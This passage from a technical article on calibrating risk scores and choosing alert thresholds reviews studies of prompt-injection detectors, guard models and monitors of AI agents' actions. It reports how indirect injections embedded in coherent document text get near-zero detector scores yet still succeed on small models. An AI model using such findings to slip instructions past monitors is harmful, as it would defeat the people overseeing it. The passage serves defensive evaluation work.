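This comes from expanding the mean of (*p* − *y*)² into variances and a covariance. The outcomes have variance *b*(1 − *b*), and the covariance between scores and outcomes is *b*(1 − *b*)*G*. Spreading the scores out increases Var(*p*), which raises the Brier score, and the covariance can offset this only if the spread puts harmful cases above harmless ones. The squared difference (*p̄* − *b*)² is the penalty for getting the overall level of risk wrong. C's mean stated probability is 32% when the true rate is 2%, so its penalty is 0.090, or 87% of its Brier score.

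Yates's split also explains why the gap between mean scores equals the skill score when a score is perfectly calibrated. Perfect calibration means that among the cases given any probability *p*, a share *p* is harmful. Two things follow:

1. The mean stated probability equals the base rate, so (*p̄* − *b*)² = 0.
2. The mean of *p* × *y* equals the mean of *p*². The covariance between scores and outcomes is then the mean of *p*² minus *b*², which is Var(*p*). Since that covariance is also *b*(1 − *b*)*G*, Var(*p*) = *b*(1 − *b*)*G*.

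Substituting both into Yates's formula gives a Brier score of *b*(1 − *b*)(1 − *G*), so the skill score is exactly *G*. B's gap and skill are both 0.36. They differ only in the fourth decimal place, because 5 harmful actions in 970 is slightly more than 0.5%. C's gap is larger, at 0.48, but its skill is −4.2.

### Reliability diagrams, calibration error and log loss

A reliability diagram is the most direct check. It groups cases into bins by stated probability and plots the share of harmful cases in each bin against the bin's mean stated probability. If the score is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. The score overstates risk where points fall below the diagonal and understates it where they fall above. C has points at (0.95, 0.50) and (0.30, 0.005), both far below the line. The plot should also show the number of cases in each bin, because a point based on only four cases can fall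 far from the diagonal by chance.

Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average distance from the diagonal weighted by the number of cases:

ECE = Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*) × |*p̄*ₖ − *o*ₖ|

The calibration error is 0 for A, 0.0002 for B and 0.30 for C. A's perfect result shows that calibration error does not measure how informative a score is.

The measured calibration error also depends on the width of the bins. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 actions score 0, the other 500 score 0.04, and each half contains ten harmful actions. With ten bins of equal width, all 1,000 actions land in the lowest bin, where the mean score and the share of harm are both 2%, so the error is zero. With fifty bins, the two halves land in different bins, each score is off by two percentage points, and the error is 0.02. Very narrow bins can overstate the error. A bin with one case compares a probability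 with an outcome of 0 or 1, so it can show a large error even if the score is perfectly calibrated.

Security scores are especially prone to the first problem because most cases score near zero. Using bins with equal numbers of cases, rather than equal widths, spreads the low scores across more bins. The error is worth computing both ways. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026), which benchmarks language models as content moderators, reports nearly identical results from the two methods, such as 0.126 and 0.123 for one model. But half the items in that benchmark were harmful, so the similarity may not hold where harm is rare.

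Published calibration errors also use two different definitions. Some studies compare the stated probability of harm with the observed share of harmful cases, as above. Others compare the model's confidence in its own answer, whether "harmful" or "harmless", with how often the answer is right. The second definition can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose a model gives a 0.1 probability of harm to 100 cases, none of them harmful, and 0.9 to another 100, of which 80 are harmful. Its confidence is 90% throughout and it is right 90% of the time overall, so its calibration error is zero under the second definition. Under the first, the error is 0.10, because the model overstates the risk by 0.10 in both groups.

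Log loss, also called negative log-likelihood, is a strictly proper alternative to the Brier score. It is the average over all cases of −ln(*p*) if the case is harmful and −ln(1 − *p*) if it is harmless. A, B and C score 0.098, 0.052 and 0.396. Log loss is much more sensitive than the Brier score to mistakes about rare events. Suppose 1% of actions of some kind are harmful and a scorer gives each a probability of 0.1%. This tenfold understatement raises the expected Brier score by less than 1%, from 0.00990 to 0.00998, but it raises the expected log loss by 25%. However, a single harmful case given a probability of zero makes log loss infinite. Software therefore usually clips probabilities slightly away from 0 and 1, and the result can depend on where it clips them.

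### Severity ratings have no Brier score

None of these measures applies directly to a severity rating from 1 to 10. The Brier score subtracts an outcome of 0 or 1 from a probability, and a rating of 7 isn't a probability. To use them, someone first has to define the event, such as "a reviewer confirms that the action caused damage", and then say how likely it is at each rating.

Dividing a rating out of ten by ten doesn't make it a calibrated probability. Suppose a reviewer model rates the 30 actions in B's upper group 9 and the other 970 actions 3. Read as 0.9 and 0.3, these ratings have a Brier score of 0.102 and a skill of −4.2. If the team instead replaces each rating with the share of harmful actions observed at that rating, 50% and 0.5%, the skill is 0.36. The ratings are the same in both cases, so the negative skill comes from dividing by ten. In vulnerability management, the same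 division would turn a CVSS severity of 9.8 into a 98% chance of exploitation, for flaws to which EPSS gives about 1% or less.

Unlike a severity rating, a model's stated confidence is meant to describe how often the model is right. Hu asked models for their confidence on a scale from 1 to 10 and rescaled the answers to run from 0 to 1. For all six general-purpose models tested, these answers were better calibrated than the probabilities the models assigned internally to the answer options. This finding applies to those models' stated confidence and does not justify rescaling severity ratings in the same way.

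### Calibration on attacks alone

When attacks are rare, a measure averaged over all cases mostly reflects the harmless ones. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) examines what such an average can hide in three published prompt-injection detectors: one from ProtectAI and two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard 2, with 86 million and 22 million parameters.

Biswas set each detector's threshold once, at the level that flagged 1% of 399 harmless prompts from a public dataset, and then kept it fixed. The thresholds came out very low, at 0.028 for ProtectAI's detector and 0.004 and 0.021 for the larger and smaller Prompt Guard. Biswas applied them to five test conditions, which the paper calls shifts, although the first uses the dataset that supplied the thresholds:

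- **Direct:** 263 attacks typed as prompts.
- **Indirect, harmful:** 60 emails and tables with scams or misinformation inserted.
- **Indirect, hijack:** 150 documents with an inserted instruction that changes the model's task, such as an order to answer in emoji.
- **Jailbreak:** 396 prompts that use role-play and similar tricks.
- **Over-defence:** 339 harmless prompts containing words typical of attacks.

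The table gives results for the four conditions that include attacks. "Error, attacks only" is the calibration error computed on attacks alone. Every attack has an outcome of 1, so this error equals 1 minus the mean score of the attacks.

| Condition | Detector | AUC | Attacks missed | Harmless flagged | Error, all cases | Error, attacks only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | ProtectAI | 0.882 | 55% | 1% | 0.238 | 0.588 |
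| Direct | Prompt Guard 86M | 0.942 | 53% | 1% | 0.302 | 0.766 |
| Direct | Prompt Guard 22M | 0.777 | 84% | 1% | 0.366 | 0.927 |
| Indirect, harmful | ProtectAI | 0.444 | 65% | 40% | 0.188 | 0.759 |
| Indirect, harmful | Prompt Guard 86M | 0.894 | 22% | 15% | 0.062 | 0.907 |
| Indirect, harmful | Prompt Guard 22M | 0.694 | 90% | 3% | 0.066 | 0.982 |
| Indirect, hijack | ProtectAI | 0.424 | 69% | 40% | 0.239 | 0.850 |
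| Indirect, hijack | Prompt Guard 86M | 0.625 | 69% | 15% | 0.159 | 0.997 |
| Indirect, hijack | Prompt Guard 22M | 0.585 | 97% | 3% | 0.159 | 0.995 |
| Jailbreak | ProtectAI | 0.986 | 14% | 1% | 0.087 | 0.169 |
| Jailbreak | Prompt Guard 86M | 0.993 | 1% | 17% | 0.028 | 0.059 |
| Jailbreak | Prompt Guard 22M | 0.955 | 8% | 20% | 0.159 | 0.364 |

Biswas's main example is the larger Prompt Guard on harmful indirect attacks. Its calibration error is 0.062 over all cases, which could seem good, but 0.907 on attacks alone. The paper proves that this can happen to any detector. If *m* of *N* cases are attacks that the detector scores near zero, they add at most *m*/*N* to the overall calibration error. Adding harmless cases with low scores increases *N* and shrinks that contribution, but the detector still misses the same attacks.

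The calibration error of 0.062 is only slightly below what a detector would get by scoring every case zero. That condition has 60 attacks among 838 cases, so such a detector would have an error of 60/838, or 0.072. In the hijack condition, it would have an error of 0.162, and both Prompt Guards got 0.159. Their overall calibration errors there reflect little more than the share of attacks in the test set.

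An error of 0.907 on attacks means that the average attack scored about 0.09, not that the detector missed 91% of them. The detector still flagged 78% of these attacks because its threshold was 0.004. The low scores would cause far more harm in a system that blocked at 0.5, or that showed the score to an analyst as the chance of an attack.

Biswas's headline measure, severity, is less informative than the calibration results. Severity is the average of 1 − *p* over missed attacks. It was between 0.99 and 1.00 wherever there were enough misses to compute it, while the share of attacks missed ranged from 1% to 97%. Severity was nearly constant mostly because the thresholds were low. A missed attack is by definition one that scored below the threshold, so with thresholds of 0.004 to 0.028, no detector could have had a severity below 0.972. The severity results are therefore weak support for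 Biswas's conclusion that these detectors are nearly certain whenever they miss.

Biswas ran the indirect attacks against two small language models with no other defence, and 41% of them worked on one and 43% on the other. Among the attacks that worked, ProtectAI's detector had missed 64% to 68%, the larger Prompt Guard 53% to 60%, and the smaller Prompt Guard 97% to 98%. The attacks that the detectors missed worked about as often as those they caught, so the detectors weren't missing only weak attacks.

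A further experiment suggests why the scores were so low. Biswas tested harmlessly worded instructions both alone and inside a document. ProtectAI's detector gave them an average score of 0.52 alone but 0.07 inside a document, where they are real indirect attacks. Length didn't cause the drop, because 600 characters of meaningless padding left the score at 0.60, while 600 characters of coherent text lowered it to 0.007. The Prompt Guards scored these instructions near zero in both positions and reacted mainly to harmful wording.

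Biswas also tested a general-purpose language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, as a judge. The score was the probability it gave to "yes" rather than "no" when asked whether a text contained an injection, and Biswas set the threshold the same way. On hijack attacks the judge had an AUC of 0.909, far better than any of the three detectors, but it missed 80.5% of the attacks. It also flagged only 0.1% of harmless documents, a tenth of the intended 1%, so the threshold was too strict for this kind of text. Biswas attributes the failure entirely to the threshold. That is plausible but not established, because the AUC alone doesn't determine how many attacks the judge would catch with a threshold that flagged 1% of these documents.

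#### Why attack-only measures need the false-positive rate

Measures computed on attacks alone are seriously flawed because a detector can get a perfect result by giving every case a score of 1. In the running example, the calibration error on harmful actions alone is 0.98 for A, 0.62 for B and 0.21 for C. C has the lowest error even though it is the only one of the three that is badly calibrated, and A has the highest even though it is perfectly calibrated. When harm is rare and hard to recognise, a well-calibrated detector has to give many harmful cases a low probability. A high error on attacks therefore shows that attacks get low scores, but not necessarily that the detector is miscalibrated.

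In Hu's results, Llama-3.1-8B had a calibration error of 0.030 on harmful items, the lowest of the six general-purpose models. Its error was low because it flagged nearly everything, including 85% of the harmless items, on which its calibration error was 0.730.

Attack-only figures are still useful when reported with the false-positive rate at the same threshold. In Biswas's tests on hijack attacks, ProtectAI's detector had a lower error on attacks than the larger Prompt Guard, 0.850 against 0.997, but it flagged 40% of the harmless documents, against 15% for Prompt Guard, and both missed 69% of the attacks. In the over-defence condition, ProtectAI's detector flagged 46% of the harmless prompts, the larger Prompt Guard 19% and the smaller one 13%, although all three thresholds were meant to flag 1%.

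### Recalibration

If a score ranks cases well but its probabilities are wrong, analysts can fit a correction using labelled cases that are not used to train or test the score. Two of the three common methods work with log odds, *z* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and convert back to a probability with the logistic function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

**Temperature scaling** replaces *p* with σ(*z*/*T*), where *T* is a single number chosen to minimise log loss. A temperature above 1 pulls probabilities towards 0.5, which helps when a model is overconfident. With *T* = 2, for example, 0.99 becomes 0.91. A probability of exactly 0.5 stays at 0.5, and no other probability crosses it.

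**Platt scaling** replaces *p* with σ(*az* + *c*), so it can shift all the scores up or down as well as stretch or compress them. It can also use a raw score in place of *z*, even if that score is not a probability.

**Isotonic regression** assumes only that the probability of harm never falls as the score rises. It sorts the cases by score, and wherever a group has a higher share of harmful cases than the next higher-scoring group, it merges the two and gives both their combined share. The resulting step function can fit a rising curve of any shape, but with few cases it also fits the noise.

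Scorer C's 0.95 needs to be lowered to 0.5 and its 0.30 to 0.005. Temperature scaling can't make both changes, because the first is towards 0.5 and the second is away from it. Platt scaling with *a* = 1.396 and *c* = −4.110 makes both changes exactly, which turns C into B. The Brier score falls from 0.103 to 0.0125, and the skill score rises from −4.2 to 0.36.

A strictly increasing correction *g* keeps the actions in the same order, so it doesn't change the AUC, the ROC curve or the detection rate at any false-positive limit. A threshold *t* on the old score flags the same actions as *g*(*t*) on the new one, so a team that corrects the scores also has to convert the threshold. A team that recalibrated C but left its threshold at 0.25 would go from flagging all 1,000 actions to flagging 30. Isotonic regression is a partial exception because merging groups creates ties, which can change the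 AUC slightly.

Shire and Kim tested this on two detectors they had trained for their prompt-injection benchmark. Temperature scaling roughly halved the better detector's calibration error, from 0.0114 to 0.0052, but its Brier score fell only from 0.0116 to 0.0108. Attacks made up about 53% of the test prompts, so its Brier skill score was already around 0.95, which left little room for improvement. At a threshold of 0.5, the same detector flagged 38% of a separate set of harmless prompts about security topics, both before and after the correction. It had scored about a third of those prompts above 0.9. Temperature scaling, like any strictly increasing correction, cannot separate them from attacks with the same scores.

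*Gate AI* (2026), a paper by the developers of a commercial detector, reports a similar pattern. Isotonic regression cut the calibration error by 80%, from 0.0081 to 0.0016, but the Brier score by only 3%, from 0.0158 to 0.0153. A large percentage improvement in calibration error may matter little if the error was already small.

Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026), in *NEXUS*, compared two of the methods on a risk score for an AI agent's planned actions. They fitted the corrections on 60 cases and tested them on 128.

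| | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.085 | 0.051 |
| Platt scaling | 0.013 | 0.041 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.012 | 0.038 |

They chose Platt scaling partly because they considered it less likely to overfit on 60 cases, which is a sound reason. They also write that it had the lowest calibration error. Their table contradicts this, but only by 0.001, which is meaningless with 128 cases spread over 15 bins. More seriously, the reported Brier score of 0.041 conflicts with another of their results. They report that the Platt-scaled score, used alone with a threshold of 0.70, caught 37.9% of the 103 unsafe plans. The other 64 must have scored below 0.70, so each adds at least 0.3² = 0.09 to the sum of squared errors. Averaged over all 128 cases, those errors put the Brier score at 0.045 or more. Anyone can run this check on a published score that comes with both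 a Brier score and a detection rate.

### How well calibrated are guard models?

Guard models are language models trained to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine of them on 12 public datasets and found most of them overconfident. The lowest average calibration errors were 14.4% for prompts (WildGuard) and 11.4% for responses (MD-Judge). A model that classified well could still be poorly calibrated. On a set of jailbreak prompts, WildGuard had an F1 score (a combination of precision and detection rate) of 92.8% and a calibration error of 34.9%.

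Those models are now old, but overconfidence persists in more recent tests. On Hu's benchmark of about 1,400 items from seven datasets, all six general-purpose models tested were overconfident, with calibration errors from 0.126 to 0.368. Four dedicated guard models had a lower average error, about 0.13 against 0.205 for the general-purpose models, on datasets that did not overlap with the guards' known training data. Of the five models Hu ranked, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest calibration error, at 0.127, but it missed 54% of harmful items, more than any other.

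Temperature scaling worked much better in Hu's study than in the 2024 study by Liu and colleagues. Hu found that it cut the calibration error of general-purpose models by a factor of 2.8 to 6. In the 2024 study, it lowered WildGuard's error on prompts only from 14.4% to 14.0% and raised MD-Judge's error on responses from 11.4% to 14.5%. The most likely explanation is how closely the fitting data resembled the test data. Hu fitted the temperature on half of the pooled items and tested it on the other half, so the two halves were alike. Liu and colleagues fitted it on one small dataset and applied it to all the others. An operator whose traffic differs from the fitting data should expect results closer to those of the 2024 study.

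Even a successful correction holds only for the base rate it was fitted to. Half of Hu's items were harmful, so a temperature fitted to them would overstate the risk in traffic where harm is rare. Likewise, a score of 0.5 from Scorer B would correspond to a probability of only 9% if the base rate were 0.2%.

Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Decision*, ran the largest of these tests on prompt injection, with 47,611 cases. They compared both Prompt Guard 2 models with Jev, a commercial model trained to produce calibrated probabilities, and with GPT-5.5 as a judge. They fitted the temperatures beforehand on separate data. The skill scores below compare their Brier scores with the base-rate reference, which is 0.882 × 0.118 = 0.104 because 88.2% of the test cases were attacks.

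| Score | AUC | Calibration error | Brier score | Log loss | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.871 | 0.541 | 0.440 | 1.432 | −3.2 |
| Prompt Guard 86M, raw | 0.757 | 0.821 | 0.817 | 5.064 | −6.8 |
| Prompt Guard 86M, temperature-scaled | 0.757 | 0.571 | 0.439 | 1.104 | −3.2 |
| GPT-5.5 judge, raw | 0.897 | 0.221 | 0.163 | 0.664 | −0.6 |
| GPT-5.5 judge, temperature-scaled | 0.897 | 0.269 | 0.165 | 0.550 | −0.6 |

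Every score in the table did worse than a constant probability of 88%. Jev and both versions of Prompt Guard did worse even than a constant 50%, which would have had a Brier score of 0.25. Jev's special training gave it no consistent advantage over an ordinary classifier with a one-number correction. Its calibration error was slightly lower than the scaled Prompt Guard's, but its log loss was higher, and their Brier scores were almost equal.

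The negative skill scores are partly due to the test set. Attacks are rare in ordinary traffic, and a detector that took this into account would give probabilities far too low for a set where almost nine in ten cases are attacks. Lan and colleagues warn against applying the pooled figures to deployment. The table also shows that temperature scaling improved the judge's log loss but worsened its calibration error, so a vendor could truthfully report either an improvement or a decline, depending on the measure chosen.

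One model can be better calibrated while another ranks cases better. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, built a guard model that compares how well a text fits the labels "safe" and "unsafe", instead of predicting the label directly. Its average calibration error was 0.0875, against 0.1384 for Qwen3Guard, a leading conventional guard. Qwen3Guard ranked cases slightly better, with an average area under the precision-recall curve of 0.941 against 0.927. Better ranking matters more to a team that will choose its own threshold from labelled cases, provided the advantage holds at the false-positive rates the team can tolerate. A team that must use the probabilities without adjustment should prefer the better-calibrated model. Lek and colleagues also report the share of cases that a model gets wrong with more than 90% confidence, which is useful if confident decisions skip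 human review.

Some published Brier scores measure error against an estimated probability instead of a 0-or-1 outcome, so they can't be compared with ordinary Brier scores. In *ProbGuard*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a guard to predict, from the first few words of a response, how likely the finished response is to be unsafe. For each test case they generated 16 continuations and used the share judged unsafe as the target. On one dataset their guard scored 0.014, and the best of 13 alternatives scored 0.115. When the outcome is 0 or 1, even a correct probability *q* has an expected squared error of *q*(1 − *q*). When the target is itself a probability, that error largely disappears, and a perfect guard would score close to zero. Most of the alternatives were also built to judge the text they were given and weren't trained to predict how a response would continue.

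## Choosing a threshold from costs, false-alarm limits and reviewer capacity

A calibrated score gives the chance that a case is harmful, but someone still has to decide how high a chance justifies a flag. There are four common rules for this.

| Rule | What it needs | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise expected cost | Calibrated scores and the relative cost of a miss and a false alarm | Whether reviewers can handle the flags |
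| Limit the false-positive rate | Scores of harmless cases | The base rate and the cost of a miss |
| Fill reviewer capacity | Scores of ordinary traffic and the number of cases reviewers can read | Whether the last few cases are worth reading |
| Maximise F1 or Youden's index | Labelled cases of both kinds | The operator's actual costs |

### Costs of misses and false alarms

Suppose a false alarm costs *F*, a miss costs *M*, and correct decisions cost nothing. For a case with probability *p* of being harmful, flagging has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*, and letting it through has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Flagging is at least as cheap when (1 − *p*) × *F* ≤ *p* × *M*, which gives the threshold:

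*t* = *F* / (*F* + *M*)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a more general version in which correct decisions can also have costs. *F* is then the extra cost of flagging a harmless case instead of passing it, and *M* is the extra cost of passing a harmful case instead of flagging it.

If a miss costs 50 and a false alarm costs 1, the threshold is 1/51, or 0.0196. At that threshold, scorer B flags its upper group of 30 actions. The 15 false alarms cost 15 and the five misses cost 250, for a total of 265. Scorer C gives every action at least 0.30, so it flags all 1,000. Its 980 false alarms bring the total to 980, only slightly less than the 1,000 that flagging nothing would cost.

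Setting C's threshold to 0.5 would bring its cost down to 265 as well. A team with an uncalibrated score can either recalibrate it or use labelled cases to calculate the total cost at every possible threshold and choose the one with the lowest. The second method needs no probabilities, but the labelled cases must have the same base rate as real traffic or be reweighted to match it.

The base rate doesn't appear in the formula because a calibrated probability already reflects it. Including it again can make the threshold badly wrong. In an example from *Risk-Calibrated Bayesian Streaming Intrusion Detection with SRE-Aligned Decisions* (2025), a false alert takes up one minute and a missed intrusion causes ten minutes of downtime, so the formula gives a threshold of 1/11, or about 0.09. The paper also includes a base rate of 1%, gets 0.91, and applies that threshold to the estimated probability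 of an incident. If that estimate is calibrated to real traffic, the system would not alert at a 90% chance of an intrusion, even though not alerting would lead to nine minutes of downtime on average and alerting would waste a tenth of a minute. A threshold of 0.91 would suit a score calibrated on data in which half the cases were attacks.

It is also easy to forget that reviewing a harmful case takes time. If a breach costs 50 and every review costs 1, a miss costs only 49 more than a correct flag, so the threshold is 1/50 instead of 1/51. The difference is larger when reviews are expensive relative to breaches. If a breach costs only twice as much as a review, the threshold should be 1/2 instead of 1/3.

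The costs can also differ from case to case. In Elkan's credit card example, refusing a legitimate purchase costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20, approving a fraudulent one loses the full amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2%. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 purchase if the chance of fraud is at least about 15%, but a $1,000 purchase if it is at least about 4%. Similarly, an agent's command to delete a production database should have a lower threshold than a command to delete a temporary file.

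The formula also shows what costs an existing threshold implies. If the score is calibrated, a threshold of *t* implies that a miss costs (1 − *t*)/*t* times as much as a false alarm. A team that blocks actions only at 0.9 or above is treating a false alarm as nine times as costly as a miss. Few security teams would say they believe that, so it's worth checking any default threshold this way.

### A limit on false positives

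Many organisations can't quantify the harm from a missed attack but know how many false alarms they can tolerate. They can set a limit on the false-positive rate and catch as many harmful cases as possible within it. Gao uses this objective for monitors of AI agents.

The rule starts with the scores of *n* harmless cases, sorted from highest to lowest. A limit of *α* allows at most *k* = *αn* false alarms, rounded down, so the threshold goes just above the score in position *k* + 1. For B, a 5% limit allows 49 false alarms among the 980 harmless actions. The 50th highest score is 0.005, and a threshold just above that gives an actual false-positive rate of 1.5%. With a 1% limit, B again flags nothing because of the tie at 0.5.

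Setting the threshold from a false-alarm limit requires neither calibrated scores nor examples of attacks, so it is practical for new systems, although the threshold will be imprecise if there are few harmless cases. It also ignores the base rate, so the flags may not be worth reading. It's often better to calculate the limit by dividing the number of false alarms the team can tolerate each day by the daily number of harmless cases. A team that can tolerate ten false alarms a day among 100,000 harmless cases needs a limit of 0.01%.

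A limit on false alarms doesn't limit the total workload. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested detection pipelines on simulated company networks. The researchers chose thresholds on three networks to allow at most ten false-positive alerts a day, then applied them to seven others. The recommended pipeline slightly exceeded the limit on average, and by more on some days. It also opened about 113 dossiers a day, each collecting the alerts about one user or machine over 24 hours. Only 6.6 of these involved no attack. Most of the rest arose because the pipeline spread suspicion from one account to connected accounts, so each detected attack produced 4.3 dossiers, compared with 1.2 for a set of tuned rules.

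The simulated networks had about 35 attacks a day, far more than most real networks would, so true alerts would normally be a smaller part of the work. But reviewers' workload depends on how many items they have to open, including false alarms.

### Reviewer capacity

A capacity rule starts from that count. If reviewers can read *K* cases out of every *N*, the threshold goes where the system flags a share *K*/*N* of all traffic. *Partial VOROS* (2025) states the condition as true positives plus false positives being no more than the capacity. In terms of the base rate *b*, detection rate *d* and false-positive rate *f*:

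*N* × (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*) ≤ *K*

Alert volumes vary widely. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic model of AI in security teams, cites a median of roughly 100 alerts a day per organisation and close to 1,000 in the largest environments, as well as reports of more than 10,000. Very few alerts may come from real attacks. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, cites one large environment in which about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks. At that rate, a team with 1,000 alerts a day would see one alert linked to a true attack about every ten days.

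When the number of reviews, *K*, is fixed, the costs of errors no longer affect which cases to pick. Every extra harmful case in the top *K* replaces a harmless one, so it removes one miss and one false alarm. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) shows that the total cost is then a constant minus the number of harmful cases caught. Only the ranking matters, so scorer C is as good as scorer B.

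Reviewer capacity should set the maximum number of reviews, but the team need not use all of it. Suppose reviewers can read 100 of the 1,000 actions. B's upper group has only 30, so using the full capacity means adding 70 chosen at random from the lower group. On average, those 70 would include 0.36 harmful actions. If a miss costs 50 and a false alarm costs 1, the extra reviews would cost about 70 and prevent about 18 in harm. If reviewers could read only 10 actions, the team would have to pick 10 of the 30 at random and would catch about five harmful ones. The costs would justify reading all 30, which is a reason to hire more reviewers. A sensible policy uses the higher of the cost-based and capacity-based thresholds.

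*PixSim* (2026), a simulator of fraud in instant payments, compared two policies for flagging payments. One set a threshold on the probability of fraud. The other flagged a share of recent payments with the highest scores and reduced that share as the queue of alerts grew. With a good scorer, the share-based policy did worse on average in every scenario, and the gap was about seven times larger when analyst capacity was halved. It kept flagging payments in quiet hours when few were suspicious, and more of its alerts expired before anyone read them. The size of the gap depends on the simulator's assumptions, but its cause would exist wherever the amount of suspicious traffic varies from hour to hour.

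### F1 and Youden's index

Researchers often choose the threshold that maximises a summary measure such as F1, without explicitly weighing costs. This choice still implies a relative cost for missed threats and false alarms, which depends on the measure and the data.

F1 combines precision and the detection rate:

F1 = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*)

*TP*, *FP* and *FN* are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves that for calibrated scores, the threshold that maximizes F1 is half the highest F1. B's highest F1 is 30/50, or 0.6, so its threshold is 0.3. The cost formula gives the same threshold when a miss is 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm.

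Scorer A gives every action 0.02, so the only choices are to flag everything or nothing. Flagging everything gives an F1 of 40/1,020, or 0.039, and flagging nothing gives zero. Maximising F1 therefore means flagging all 1,000 actions, as though a miss cost 50 times as much as a false alarm. This implied cost ratio has risen from 2.3 to 50 because the scorer is worse, although the actions and their consequences are the same as before. Lipton and colleagues prove that flagging everything maximises F1 for any uninformative score, whatever the base rate.

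Maximizing F1 can also make the decision on one case depend on the others in its batch. In an example from the same paper, a case with a probability of 0.1 is flagged if it has the highest probability in its batch. In a large batch where every other case has a probability of 0.5, the best F1 is about 2/3 and the threshold is half that, about 1/3, so the same case is not flagged. Since F1 can't exceed 1, the threshold on a calibrated score can't exceed 0.5. Maximizing F1 therefore can never give false alarms more weight than missed cases.

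Youden's index, which medical researchers often use to set cutoffs, is the detection rate minus the false-positive rate. Its maximum over all thresholds is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance. *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) showed that maximising the index weights a miss (1 − *b*)/*b* times as heavily as a false alarm, where *b* is the base rate. On a calibrated score, the resulting threshold equals the base rate. At a base rate of 2%, a miss counts as much as 49 false alarms. At 0.2% it counts as much as 499, although a missed attack doesn't do ten times more damage just because attacks are ten times rarer.

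Smits allows that this weighting can suit some uses, such as a first screening test for a rare disease where a positive result only leads to a visit to a doctor, but objects to using the index by default. Smits also points out that developers who haven't worked out the costs don't need a threshold yet and can use the AUC to assess the score.

### When the costs are uncertain

Many security teams could agree that a miss costs between 20 and 100 times as much as a false alarm, even though few could defend an exact figure such as 50. Teams that agree on a range can compare scores by their average loss over it.

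The Brier score already does this for the widest possible range. Scale the costs so that a false alarm costs *c* and a miss costs 1 − *c*. The best threshold for a calibrated score is then *c*. Now let *c* take every value from 0 to 1 with equal weight:

- A harmless case with score *p* is a false alarm whenever *c* is at or below *p*. Its average loss is the integral of *c* from 0 to *p*, which is *p*²/2.
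- A harmful case with score *p* is a miss whenever *c* is above *p*. Its average loss is the integral of 1 − *c* from *p* to 1, which is (1 − *p*)²/2.

Both results are half the squared error, so the average loss is half the Brier score. Flores and colleagues trace this result to work from 1966. Their main theorem leaves out the factor of one half, but the proof in their appendix includes it. The omission doesn't affect comparisons between scores. Log loss is a similar average that gives more weight to extreme cost ratios.

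The drawback of averaging over all thresholds is that most of them are irrelevant. Half of the range from 0 to 1 consists of thresholds above 0.5, where a false alarm costs more than a miss. Flores and colleagues therefore derive a version limited to thresholds between *l* and *u*. Clip every score to that range, so that anything below *l* becomes *l* and anything above *u* becomes *u*, and do the same to the outcomes 0 and 1. With the factor of one half restored:

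average loss = [mean of (*y* − clipped *p*)² − mean of (*y* − clipped *y*)²] / (2(*u* − *l*))

At thresholds from 0.01 to 0.05, a miss counts as 99 to 19 times as bad as a false alarm. The three scorers compare as follows over this range.

| Average loss per 1,000 actions | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All thresholds from 0 to 1 | 9.8 | 6.2 | 51.4 |
| Thresholds from 0.01 to 0.05 | 18.2 | 5.3 | 29.4 |

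B is best on both measures, but C looks less bad in the realistic range. When misses are this harmful, the ordinary Brier score overstates how bad it is to flag everything.

Limiting the range of thresholds sometimes changes which model ranks best. Flores and colleagues compared models of breast cancer risk, for which guidelines recommend preventive treatment at thresholds between 1.66% and 3%. A model tuned for a 2% threshold had the worst ordinary Brier score, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for the others, but it had the lowest loss within the range that doctors use, 0.000545 against 0.000662.

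Like the cost formula, this measure assumes that users will treat the score as a probability. It penalises a badly calibrated score even if a different threshold would make the score useful, so a team that plans to recalibrate should do that first. The result can also depend on the range, so the team should agree on the range before comparing models.

Published research rarely evaluates classifiers this way. Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences, one each on machine learning, fairness and accountability, and health. Among papers with yes-or-no classifiers, 55.8% at the machine-learning conference and 61.3% at the fairness conference reported accuracy, which is the right measure only if a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful. At the health conference, 78.8% reported the AUC. Fewer than 15% used the Brier score or another proper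 scoring rule. The researchers checked only a few of the model's classifications by hand, and the survey didn't cover security conferences, but the differences are large enough that moderate errors wouldn't change the overall pattern.

### Reviewers who disagree and tire

The cost formula assumes that whether a case is harmful is a matter of fact, and that flagging a harmful case stops the harm. Both assumptions can fail when a flag goes to a person. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) examines how this affects the choice of threshold.

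Turan labelled 125 actions by coding agents, most of them chosen to be difficult. There were 42 safe actions, 52 that needed a person's approval and 31 that should be blocked. A set of rules and a language model gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100, and actions at or above the threshold went to a reviewer. Turan assigned these costs:

| Correct label | Allowed automatically | Sent to a person |
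|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 1 |
| Needs approval | 5 | 0 |
| Should be blocked | 50 | 1 |

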